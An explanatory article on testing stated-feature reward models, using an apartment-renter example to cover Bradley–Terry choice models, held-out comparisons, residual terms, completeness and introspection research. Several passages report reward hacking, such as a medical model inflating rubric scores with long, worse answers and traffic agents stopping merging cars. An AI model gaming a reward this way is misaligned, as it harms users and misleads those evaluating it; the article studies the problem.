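# Testing the features people say they care about: held-out comparisons and residual terms in reward models

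## What is a stated-feature reward model, and how can it go wrong?

A reward model is a function that assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. The options can be chatbot replies, manoeuvres of a self-driving car or apartments on a letting site. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge samples of an AI system's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and developers train the system to score highly on the reward model. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use this method because rewards are difficult to write by hand. Success is hard to define and measure in many tasks, and systems trained on a badly written reward find ways to score well without doing the task.

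The usual reward model for a chatbot is a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that returns a single score (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). It may predict well, but nobody can tell from its parameters why one reply outscored another. A stated-feature reward model is a readable alternative. Its builder asks people what matters to them, turns each answer into a measurable property of the option (a stated feature), and scores options by a weighted sum of those features or another formula that a person can follow.

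Language-model developers now calculate rewards the same way, using rubrics. A judge, usually another language model, checks a reply against a list of criteria, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward as the weighted sum of the criterion scores. Experts or other models often write the criteria, rather than the person who will read the reply, but the sum can still fail in most of the same ways.

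### From features to a choice

The usual raw material is the pairwise comparison: a person sees two options and picks one. People find this easier than giving ratings, and their answers are more consistent, but each answer carries little information, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. To get from scores to choices, researchers mostly use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

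P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two options, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as A pulls ahead. In a linear feature reward, R is a weighted sum:

R(A) = w·φ(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + … 

where each φ is the value of one feature and each w is its weight.

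Take a renter, Ana, who says that she cares about rent, light and commute, and suppose that the weights below describe her.

| Feature | Weight | Apartment A | Apartment B | Contribution to R(A) − R(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | −0.5 per €100 a month | €1,400 | €1,200 | −1.0 |
| Light | +0.4 per hour of direct sun | 5 hours | 2 hours | +1.2 |
| Commute | −0.6 per 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | +0.6 |

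Apartment A scores −7.0 + 2.0 − 1.2 = −6.2, and B scores −6.0 + 0.8 − 1.8 = −7.0. The difference is 0.8, and the logistic function of 0.8 is 0.69, so the model predicts that Ana will choose A 69% of the time.

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two apartments' scores. Adding ten points to every apartment changes no probability, so we cannot tell from choices between apartments how good any one of them is. Liu and colleagues make the same point about reward models in general. They also note that with a linear reward, estimating the weights from choices amounts to a logistic regression on feature differences. Weights estimated this way are called fitted weights. Many versions of the rule multiply the difference by a coefficient for how consistently the person chooses. With a coefficient of 3, Ana would pick A 92% of the time. Choices alone cannot separate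 that coefficient from the overall size of the weights, so a person with large fitted weights may care more about every feature or may just choose more consistently.

### What people can state

Ana can name the features that matter to her, which determines the terms in the sum but not their weights. She can also say how much each feature matters by rating its importance from 0 to 100, ranking the features, or dividing 100 points among them. These answers are stated weights. Or, after picking A over B, she can say which feature decided her choice.

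A feature query asks for this last piece of information. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people teaching a simulated car to drive which feature was "most responsible for the difference in your preference" after each comparison. Their model of the answer resembles the Bradley–Terry rule. The chance that a person names a feature grows exponentially with the feature's weight multiplied by the size of the gap between the two options on that feature. For Ana, with a consistency coefficient of 1 and ignoring the signs of the weights, the chance of being named is 42% for light, 35% for rent and 23% for commute. Rent gets a large share even though the rent gap favours B. Basu and colleagues allow this by design, so that a person can still name the main consideration after choosing the wrong option by mistake. They also mention the stricter alternative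 of allowing only features that favour the chosen option.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains all three kinds of statement from one group of 1,500 people, who filled in a survey about their preferences and then rated replies from chatbots. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analyses the dataset, describes a free-text question about what the person wants an AI to do, sliders for the importance of attributes such as factuality and safety, and, after each conversation, ratings of how much each attribute counted in choosing the best reply.

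### Five ways to fail

Suppose that apartment A is above a bar. Ana did not think to list noise, but it bothers her enough to take 1.5 points off A, and her real chance of choosing A is 33%. Such omissions are common. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to list everything relevant to choosing a business school, a decision the students had recently made for themselves. The researchers then showed them a master list of 28 objectives and asked them to tick the relevant ones. The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 on average and had come up with only 6.0 of those unaided. Ticking a box takes little effort, so some of the extra objectives may be padding. But the students also left out objectives they ranked highly, which padding explains less well. Of these students, 71% had failed to list at least one of their own top five objectives,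 and 10% had missed the most important one.

This matters for any method that draws conclusions from what people leave out. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which features were important to a choice, treat the unmentioned ones as irrelevant, and create extra training comparisons by swapping the unmentioned values between the options. This gets more training data from each answer. But if the data include noise levels and Ana forgot to mention noise, the extra comparisons will teach the model that she doesn't care about it.

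A stated feature may also have no effect on choices. Ana says that light matters, as most people would, but her choices never depend on it. Without the 1.2 points for light, her chance of choosing A drops to 40%. Psychologists have long suspected that people often explain their choices with plausible theories of what should have mattered. Chen and colleagues list this among the reasons to expect a gap between what people state and what they reward.

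More often, perhaps, the feature is right and the weight is wrong. If each extra €100 of rent really lowers an apartment's value to Ana by a full point rather than half a point, she chooses A 45% of the time. Some of the error comes from how the question is asked. Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000), in *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods*, found that rating each feature separately and sharing out points among the features produce very different profiles of weights. Slider ratings also tend to crowd near the top of the scale. In the data that Chen and colleagues analysed, the average importance was 89.6 out of 100 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factuality and 86.8 for fluency, and 33 of the 1,396 participants gave all seven attributes the same number. Sliders also have no units, so a rating of 80 for light can't be converted into how many euros an hour of sun is worth. And rent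 can matter enormously to Ana in general without affecting her choice between two apartments whose rents differ by €20.

A reward model can also go wrong because a feature is measured badly. The letting site may estimate hours of sun from window size, and A's large windows face a wall. With one real hour of sun instead of five, Ana's chance of choosing A is 31%, although everything she stated was true. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives a traffic example in which the goal was to shorten commutes, but the reward was for high average speed. Small models learned to merge cars smoothly onto a highway. Larger ones stopped the merging cars on the ramp, so traffic on the highway flowed faster while the average commute grew longer.

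Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards. By their count, the true objective fell in only one of the four cases with wrong weights, but in three of the four where the reward replaced the intended quantity with a different one. Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the sorting is debatable, because they count a pandemic policy that ignored political cost as a replacement when it looks more like a missing feature. One of the wrongly weighted rewards they counted as harmless also did damage when training ran longer. Still, the pattern suggests that a builder should worry about what the features measure at least as much as about their weights.

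When a language model scores the features, it can be fooled. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, to check the criteria. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% (by weight) of the criteria the judge newly credited early in training, and 65% of those it newly credited by the end. With a better judge, the figure was between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Yet even then, evaluators who saw no rubric preferred the model as it was before training. Its answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics did too little to penalise that. Better scoring fixed much of the measurement problem but didn't add the features missing from the rubrics.

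The last failure comes from adding the feature scores together. Consider apartment C, which costs €800, gets 6 hours of sun and is 60 minutes from Ana's work. It scores −4.0 + 2.4 − 3.6 = −5.2, one point higher than A, so the model gives C a 73% chance of beating A. But Ana has to take a child to school first and cannot accept a commute over 45 minutes, so she will never choose C. Raising the weight on commuting does not fix this. To lower C's chance to 1%, the weight would have to rise from 0.6 to 2.0 per ten minutes, and the model would then predict that Ana picks A over B 90% of the time because of a ten-minute difference she hardly minds.

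In a weighted sum, points for minor, easily added features can outweigh a fatal flaw, and training can exploit that. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports on a small language model trained on medical questions with a weighted-sum rubric. Its score on checklists of the kind it was trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on physician-written criteria not used in training, which measure whether the answer gets the decision right for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the five-word prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, and giving credit only when every item in a group held recovered a third of the loss. The study's full method, which also voids a group's credit for stated failures such as delaying urgent care, reached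 36.8. That is still well below the untrained model's score, so the weighted sum accounts for only part of the decline. A language model, not clinicians, graded the answers.

Some preferences may not break down into features. Peng and colleagues concede that a person can prefer a football to a basketball without caring about a ball's bounciness, colour or size.

### Testing the features, or adding what they miss

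A single choice cannot show which of these problems has occurred, or whether any has. If Ana picks B, she may hate the noise or care nothing for light, or the model may be right, since a 69% forecast for A leaves B a 31% chance. Testing the model takes many choices that were not used to set the weights, called held-out comparisons. Ana might judge a hundred pairs of apartments, with eighty used to fit the model and twenty used only to check its predictions. Without that separation, a model with enough features can match her past choices by luck. A poor result on the twenty shows that something is wrong with the features, the weights, the measurements or the sum. A good result supports the model only for apartments like those in the test. If none of them was above a bar, the test would not reveal that the model leaves out noise.

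The other remedy is to let the model learn whatever the stated features leave out:

R = w·φ + r

The residual term r is a learned function, typically a neural network, that takes the whole option as input, including the photographs, the street address, and the text of the listing. Adding it usually improves predictions. For example, it might detect the bar from the address, or learn that Ana won't choose an apartment more than 45 minutes from her work.

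Adding a residual term makes part of the score opaque again. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, study the same tradeoff in classifiers that reason from named concepts, such as whiskers and a tail for a cat, with an extra channel for everything else. The more such a model relies on the extra channel, the more accurate and the less interpretable it becomes, and in the extreme it can bypass the concepts altogether. They give an example of a model whose final formula is an easily read weighted sum, but one unnamed input to it already contains the answer. They also show that a model with a simple formula may need the extra channel even when its concepts leave nothing out, because the formula can't combine them properly. A large residual therefore doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

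The weights on the stated features can also be misleading when a model has a residual. A model that gives light a weight of 0.4 and has nothing about light in its residual predicts exactly the same choices as a model that gives light a weight of zero but has a residual that computes the hours of sun from the photographs. The zero weight in the second model wrongly suggests that light has no influence on its scores.

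## How do you test stated features against held-out comparisons?

A held-out test fits several models to one set of choices and scores them all on another. In a running example with invented numbers, a rental site recruits 100 renters, including Ana. Each renter says which features matter and how much, then judges 40 pairs of apartments. The site sets aside four pairs from each renter, 400 in all, and fits its models to the other 3,600. It decides which features to include and how to measure them before anyone looks at the 400 test choices. If the site checked the results, added a noise measurement and tested again on the same pairs, those pairs would have become part of the fitting.

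Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data than a single split because every observation is used for both fitting and testing. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, use the standard version. They divide the data at random into ten parts, fit each model to nine of them, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. They report the average of the ten test errors.

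### What to hold out

Holding out random pairs tests whether a model can predict other choices by the same people among the same apartments. This is the easiest test to pass. If apartment 12 appears in thirty training pairs and three test pairs, a flexible model can learn that renters like apartment 12 without learning why they like it.

To rule that out, the site can hold out some apartments by removing every pair that contains them from the training data. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways to split data from experiments in which people play simple games. Dividing the individual plays at random tests predictions about games already in the data, while holding out whole games tests how well a model extrapolates from one game to another. A stated-feature reward model may do relatively well on new options, because its weights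 apply to any apartment with a known rent, light and commute. Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that economic theories might similarly predict less accurately than machine learning on familiar problems but transfer better to new ones, though they leave the question open.

Holding out people tests how well the site can predict the choices of a renter who has just signed up. She can state her weights in a minute but has made no choices, so the test compares predictions from her stated weights with predictions from the average fitted weights of earlier renters. If she has made a few choices, the test can also compare predictions based on those. Fudenberg and colleagues held out both 71 people and 45 of the 50 gambles. They used each new person's answers on the five remaining gambles to assign the person to one of three groups, then predicted the other answers from the group's model. Chen and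 colleagues made the corresponding comparison for chatbots, between predictions based on a person's stated priorities and predictions based on the same person's other conversations.

Testing a model on later sessions can show whether preferences last. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions of 60 pairs over up to two weeks. They fitted a model to each person's choices in one session and tested it on later sessions. For the 153 people with the least stable answers and the least stable fitted models, the error rate rose with the number of choices since training. This trend was clear for three of the four training sessions and marginal for the other, and it was weaker for everyone else. A random split would have hidden the drift by mixing choices from every session into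 both the training and the test data. Two weeks is short compared with the life of a reward model, and the study doesn't measure how far preferences drift in a year.

### A ladder of models

You can't tell much about what is wrong with a model from a single accuracy figure. The site learns more by scoring a series of models on the same 400 pairs, where each model can use something the previous one could not.

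| Model | Accuracy (invented) | Completeness | Likely reason for a gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 0% | |
| Stated weights as given | 60% | 42% | The statements carry information about the choices |
| Refitted weights on the same features | 64% | 58% | Some stated weights were wrong |
| Flexible model of the same features | 66% | 67% | A weighted sum combines the features badly |
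| Black-box benchmark, given the whole listing | 74% | 100% | Features are missing or badly measured |

The baseline is 50% only if the site randomises which apartment appears on the left. Otherwise a rule such as "always pick the left one" could score higher, and the baseline should be that rule's score.

Slider ratings have no units, so the site has to convert them before it can score the stated weights "as given." It might divide each feature by its typical spread across apartments, multiply by the slider rating, and use the training choices to estimate one coefficient for how consistently the renter chooses. Another conversion could give a different score, so the site should choose one in advance and report it. The ten-point gain over chance doesn't prove that renters know their own weights, because nearly everyone prefers a cheap, bright apartment near work, and a model that weights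 all the features equally already gets the direction of each preference right. The site can test whether Ana's particular ratings add anything by scoring her choices with another renter's stated weights and checking whether those do just as well.

Refitting keeps Ana's features but estimates their weights from choices. In the example this adds four points, so the stated weights achieve 10 of the 14 points that the refitted model gains over chance, or 71%. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) makes a similar comparison for theories of how people value gambles, scoring them with parameter values from earlier literature and fitting nothing to the test data. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, expected utility 85%, and disappointment aversion only 3%. Those parameters came from previous experiments rather than from people's statements,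 so the figures don't predict how well stated weights will do. But they show that, on the same data, a formula used without fitting can lose little of its completeness or nearly all of it, depending on the formula.

Refitting can also make predictions worse, because eight weights estimated from a renter's 36 training choices will be unsteady. The site can reduce this problem by pulling each renter's weights towards the average for all renters. If the refitted model still predicts no better than the stated weights, the stated weights may be good, or there may be too few choices to improve on them.

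The flexible model receives the same features but can combine them in any way. A set of decision trees, for example, could learn that Ana never accepts a commute over 45 minutes. In *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) used such models to distinguish missing features from badly combined ones. They asked people to imitate eight flips of a fair coin, then predicted the last flip from the first seven. Established theories captured about 15% of the predictable variation. Standard learning algorithms, given features that earlier research had identified, came close to the best achievable score, which showed that researchers had known roughly the right features but combined them poorly.

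A builder can achieve a gain of this kind and still keep a readable formula. In *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories*, Fudenberg and Liang (2020) compared decision trees with a simple rule for games, that players choose the action with the best average payoff. They examined the 14 of 86 games where the trees predicted correctly and the rule did not. In each, another action had almost the same average payoff as the one the rule predicted but less variation, and players tended to prefer it. After they added one parameter for dislike of risk, the rule predicted at least as well as the trees.

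The black-box benchmark is a flexible model given everything the renter was shown, including the photographs, map and text. In the example, it gains eight points over the flexible model of the stated features, the largest step after the first. The bar under apartment A would contribute to this gap, and so would a bad estimate of sunlight, because the photographs may show the wall opposite the windows. To distinguish the two, the site can measure the sunlight properly and refit the flexible model of the stated features. If accuracy rises from 66% towards 74%, the sunlight estimate was the problem. Chen and colleagues similarly reason that if a measurement mismatch explains why stated and fitted weights disagree about chatbot replies, the agreement should improve as the measures get closer to how people perceive the replies. Another explanation they consider is that weights change with the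 request. A renter might care about the commute when moving for a job but hardly at all when looking for a summer let. Giving the reason for the move to the benchmark but not to the stated-feature models will also widen the gap.

### Completeness

Completeness expresses each step of the ladder as a share of what is achievable. In the definition by Fudenberg and colleagues,

completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best)

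where E is the error on held-out data, E_naive belongs to a crude baseline such as guessing, and E_best is the lowest error that any model could reach with the available information. The refitted model in the example is wrong 36% of the time, guessing 50% and the black box 26%, so its completeness is (50 − 36) / (50 − 26), or 58%.

Raw error can badly misrepresent how well a theory predicts. Fudenberg and colleagues tested prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and value gains and losses differently, on 8,906 answers from 179 students. The students had said what sure payment they would consider as good as each of 50 gambles. The theory's mean squared error was 68.43, compared with 103.81 for the baseline and a lowest achievable error of 65.58. Its completeness, the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that it achieved, was therefore 92%, even though its raw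 error looks large. In the coin-imitation task, guessing gives an error of 0.25, the best existing theory reached 0.2492, and no model could have got below about 0.2441. That theory was therefore 14% complete, even though its raw error looks no better than guessing. The 14% is rough, because the standard error on the theory's score, 0.0007, is almost as large as its improvement over guessing.

A model's measured completeness depends on what information the benchmark uses. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that adding a new measured feature doesn't change an existing model's error, while the best achievable error falls or stays the same. A model can therefore be complete for one set of features and incomplete for a larger one. In the coin task, the best possible model based on the number of heads in the first seven flips achieves only 59% of the improvement available from the full sequence.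 A researcher whose benchmark used only the number of heads would have called that model 100% complete. The letting site would make the same mistake if it used the flexible model of stated features as its benchmark. The refitted model would gain 14 of 16 points and look 88% complete, and nothing in that result would suggest that renters also care about noise.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) automatically extracted readable features from seven datasets of human judgements on AI replies. On average, the features achieved 84% of the gain over chance that a model got from the numerical text summaries the features were extracted from, and 67% of the gain of a reward model trained on the full text.

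The best achievable error is itself an estimate. In the gamble and coin experiments, many people faced the same problem, so Fudenberg and colleagues could use their average answer as the prediction. Apartments with photographs rarely repeat, so the site has to rely on a machine-learning model that may not reach the lowest possible error. The calculated completeness is then an upper bound, since a better benchmark would lower it. Too little data also makes the estimate less accurate. In the 2019 version of the completeness study, the averaging method had an error of 0.2592 with a tenth of the coin data, higher than the error from guessing. A sensible check, also used in that study, is to train the benchmark on part of the data. If its score is still improving between 70% and 100% of the training pairs, the site should collect more data before calculating any ratio.

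The benchmark also needs to include information about who is choosing if the other models do. Fudenberg and colleagues' 92% figure counts all differences between people as noise, because prospect theory and the benchmark each made one prediction for everybody. When they sorted people into three groups, the lowest achievable error dropped from about 66 to 55. If a site uses Ana's own weights in its stated-feature model but compares it with a black box trained to predict an average renter's choices, it could find its model more than 100% complete.

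High completeness is weaker evidence for a model that could have fitted almost any data. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) generated random answers to the gambles, requiring only basic patterns such as preferring more money to less, and found that prospect theory fitted most of them well. According to Fudenberg and Liang's figures, its average distance from the made-up answers was a quarter of the baseline's, so its 92% completeness is partly due to its flexibility. A list of sixty stated features may also fit well because it is flexible. If three features reach the same completeness as sixty, the short list is stronger evidence that its features describe how people choose.

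### How much is noise?

The black-box benchmark still gets 26% of the test pairs wrong. Some of these errors may be unavoidable for any model, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. The site measures repeat agreement by showing Ana some pairs twice, well apart and with the sides swapped, and counting how often she picks the same apartment.

The highest achievable accuracy, or ceiling, can be higher than repeat agreement. Suppose Ana picks her favourite in a pair with probability q each time, independently. Her two answers match with probability q² + (1 − q)², but a model that always predicts her favourite is right with probability q. At q = 0.85, repeat agreement is about 75% and the ceiling is 85%. If she instead chooses at random in half the pairs and always makes the same choice in the other half, repeat agreement and the ceiling are both 75%. For an average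 repeat agreement of a, the ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. At 75% agreement, the black box is therefore between 1 and 11 points short of the ceiling, and the refitted model's completeness is between 40% and 56% rather than 58%.

Keswani and colleagues included six repeated pairs in their kidney study, each shown twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, participants gave their less usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. A person who does so 20% of the time will match a previous answer on only 68% of repeats. Answers were steadiest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and less steady when the features favoured different patients, as the Bradley–Terry rule predicts for options with similar scores. The repeated pairs should therefore be as hard as the rest of the test, because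 repeating only easy pairs would make the ceiling look too high.

Memory can also inflate repeat agreement, so Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of features and the positions of the patients to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. A real change of mind lowers agreement. Comparing repeats within one session with repeats across sessions helps to separate a change of mind from carelessness, though a tired participant can look like either. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier kidney study, used the same approach with up to ten sessions in two weeks. People who come back that often may be more careful than most. In the later study, two-thirds of the 1,227 participants who passed every attention check did not complete three sessions.

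### Is a four-point gain real?

Refitting the weights raised accuracy from 60% to 64%. On 400 pairs that is 16 more correct predictions, and a different 400 pairs would have given a different number. The calculation should use the fact that both models faced the same pairs. Suppose that refitting changed 10% of the predictions, or 40 of them. A changed prediction in a two-way choice goes either from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so 28 must have improved and 12 worsened. With c for the share of predictions that changed, g for the gain and n for the number of pairs,

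standard error = √((c − g²) / n) = √((0.10 − 0.04²) / 400) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 7 points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of pairs would give a standard error of 3.4 points and hide a real difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for both cases, and for choosing the number of test items in advance.

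The flexible model's two-point gain, however, could be due to chance. If that model also changed 10% of predictions, the interval for its gain runs from −1 to 5 points, and the site would need about 2,000 test pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size. Until it tests that many, the site has no good evidence that the weighted sum is the problem.

The standard error of 1.6 points may be too small, because the 400 pairs come from only 100 people. If refitting helps one of Ana's test pairs, it probably helps her others. In the extreme case, where each renter's four results are perfectly correlated, the standard error doubles to about 3.1 points and the four-point gain is no longer convincing. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, cites evidence that standard errors corrected for this kind of clustering can be more than three times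 the uncorrected ones. The simplest remedy is to resample whole renters, with all their pairs, and recalculate every accuracy and completeness figure each time.

With limited data, a held-out score can favour the wrong formula. In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) used expected utility theory to simulate answers to 50 gambles, then used cross-validation to choose between that theory and a rival with the same number of parameters. The rival can fit a wider range of behaviour, and cross-validation chose the true theory in only 68% of runs. When the answers came from the rival theory instead, cross-validation chose correctly in more than 99% of runs. For the same reason, a flexible model's narrow win over a weighted sum deserves some suspicion.

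### Accuracy or log-likelihood

Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each forecast falls, so it does not change if refitting moves a correct forecast from 55% to 80%. Log-likelihood also takes the size of the probability into account. It is the average natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. A forecast of 50% for every comparison scores −0.69, and higher is better.

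In pairs like the original A and B, Ana chooses A 69% of the time. A model that forecasts 69% has an accuracy of 69% and an average log-likelihood of −0.62. A model with the same weights but a consistency coefficient of 3 forecasts 92%. It has the same accuracy, but its average log-likelihood is −0.83, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. This problem is especially likely with stated weights, because a renter's ratings don't measure how consistently she chooses, so the site should fit the coefficient before scoring them.

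You can calculate completeness using either accuracy or log-likelihood. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang define it for squared error and for log-likelihood, and Cueva interprets the log-likelihood version as the share of the available data compression that a model achieves. Accuracy and log-likelihood can rank models differently. Accuracy is the natural choice if the model will only pick winners. If developers will train a system on the reward, log-likelihood is the better choice because the size of the reward differences also matters.

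### Testing one feature at a time

The ladder tests the features together. To test light separately, the site removes it, refits the remaining weights and scores the smaller model on the test pairs. If accuracy doesn't fall, renters may mention light but then ignore it.

Correlated features complicate this test. Large apartments cost more, so rent and floor area carry much of the same information. Dropping either one might lower accuracy from 64% to 63%, while dropping both lowers it to 57%. Anyone who looked only at the single-feature results would conclude that neither mattered. The fitted weights also become unreliable, because many combinations of rent and area weights predict the choices almost equally well. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes a regression of 15,000 preferences between chatbot replies on 24 features and warns that individual effects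 may be unreliable for features whose estimated effects were correlated. More data of the same kind helps only slowly. Adding pairs that go against the usual correlation, such as a small expensive apartment against a large cheap one, is more efficient.

Another approach is to start from a black box and add features. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compares a reward model given only the text of a reply with versions that also receive one named feature, or all of them. This measures only what a feature adds to the text model, so people may still care a great deal about a feature that brings no gain, because the text model may already capture it.

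### Which pairs belong in the test

If both apartments in every test pair have the same rent, the rent term in R(A) − R(B) is always zero. Weights of −0.5 and −50 then give identical predictions, and more pairs of this kind won't show which is right. Movva and colleagues call the features that differ within pairs the dataset's measurable preferences, and they recommend checking them before paying people to choose. Small differences cause a milder version of the problem. In Cueva's simulations, when the sums of money in the gambles varied little, the parameter for how people value money had hardly any effect on the predicted answers. Similarly, if rents differ by only €20, testing the model without rent gives very little evidence about whether renters care about rent.

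The mix of pairs can also greatly change completeness. Fudenberg and colleagues tested one model of how people play unfamiliar games on several sets of games. It was 68% complete on games where no action was plainly inferior to another, and 97% complete on games where one action had a much higher average payoff than the rest. A letting site could likewise inflate its completeness score by testing on pairs in which one apartment is cheaper, brighter and closer to work than the other.

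Pairs built only from the stated features can't reveal what people failed to state. Keswani and colleagues described each hypothetical kidney patient by only eight features, and drew the values for most pairs independently at random. This is excellent for estimating weights, because the features are uncorrelated. But the descriptions left out the patient's age, so participants' choices can't show whether they care about it. A black box given the full description would receive the same eight features as the weighted sum, so any gap between the two could only come from how they combine the features. Algorithms that choose queries to estimate the weights of known features, as in some driving experiments, can't find missing features either. To find those, the site needs real listings, with all the details that nobody thought to put in the model.

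A test can detect some influences only if it varies them on purpose. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compares the reasons language models gave for choosing hotels with the effect of each attribute on their choices. The models mentioned a hotel's position in the list in at most 0.7% of their reasons, yet position accounted for 4.1% of the total influence on their choices. A test with a fixed order would have missed this effect. The study tested AI systems, but the design would work just as well with renters.

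The site can also search for comparisons that its model gets wrong. Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to predict where their rule for games would do badly, used it to generate new games, and found that people did depart from the rule in them. Pairs selected this way are useful for diagnosis, but they belong in a separate test set because they would understate the model's accuracy on ordinary apartments.

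### Prediction is not cause

In many buildings the higher floors are both brighter and quieter. Suppose Ana cares only about quiet. Light will still predict her choices, it will pass a held-out test on apartments from the same buildings, and dropping it will lower accuracy. Movva and colleagues likewise caution that the features they identify correlate with people's choices but may not cause them, and that a model can still learn to reward those features.

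The difference matters once someone uses the reward to make choices. A site that searches for the brightest apartments will eventually offer Ana a ground-floor flat with a glass front on a busy street. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studies this problem in simulated tasks, where features with no causal role happened to correlate with the true reward. Training on the learned reward took the system much further from the situations in the preference data, into ones where the correlation might no longer hold.

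To answer the causal question, the site could run an experiment that shows some renters a listing with five hours of sun and others an otherwise identical listing with two. A renter who reads "five hours" may still assume a higher floor, so the listing should also state the floor and the noise level. But the more details the site specifies and controls, the more its pairs resemble the kidney patients, which cannot show the effect of anything people forgot to mention. The site therefore needs real listings to find other features that matter, in addition to constructed pairs that test the effect of light.

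## How well do people know which features drive their choices?

A rental site that finds a gap between a user's stated and fitted weights can't immediately tell what caused it. The site may have measured sunlight badly or left out noise levels. Laboratory studies can rule out both problems by describing each option in a table, so that the model receives exactly the features that participants saw. If a participant's stated weights still disagree with her fitted weights, either she doesn't know how she chose or the researchers estimated her weights badly. Psychologists have argued for half a century about which explanation is right.

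### The sceptical case

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none of them mentioned its position, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by thinking of a plausible cause for it, rather than by looking back at how they made it, so they are right only when the real cause is a plausible one.

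Another experiment in the same paper tests this theory more directly. Women read a job application in which the researchers varied five details, including the applicant's grades, her looks and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The women rated the applicant and said how much each detail had affected their ratings. The reported effects correlated with the real ones at .94 for ratings of intelligence, but at −.31 for liking, .14 for sympathy and .11 for flexibility. Outsiders who never read the application and only guessed how such details would affect them matched the women's accuracy on all four ratings. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

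This evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. The stockings were identical, so the study can't show whether people know how much weight they give to features that do differ. Each woman in the application experiment read only one version, so the researchers could estimate average effects but couldn't tell whether any particular woman was wrong about herself. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their data don't hold up once you allow for participants responding to what the experimenters seemed to want. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal.

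In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice. In some trials, they used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants missed most of these swaps, an effect called choice blindness, and explained choices they had not made, sometimes by citing details that only the substituted face had. A fluent explanation of a choice is therefore poor evidence that the feature it names decided the choice. The experiment doesn't show, however, that people's explanations of their real choices are usually false.

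The older work closest to reward modelling compares the weights experts report with weights estimated from their judgements by regression. Most of the participants were clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from test scores or stockbrokers assessing shares. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed these studies in 1971, and Nisbett and Wilson summarise their findings. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that the studies "all found serious discrepancies between subjective and objective relative weights". Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all the studies had found some agreement. They attributed this to training, since a stockbroker can repeat the weights given in textbooks without assessing any shares.

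### A hundred choices, then a report

These older studies assumed that everyone calculates a full weighted sum. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that this assumption made people look less self-aware than they are. Their five studies had 1,144 participants in total. Two were about hypothetical homes to rent, one was about real films, and two tested outside observers.

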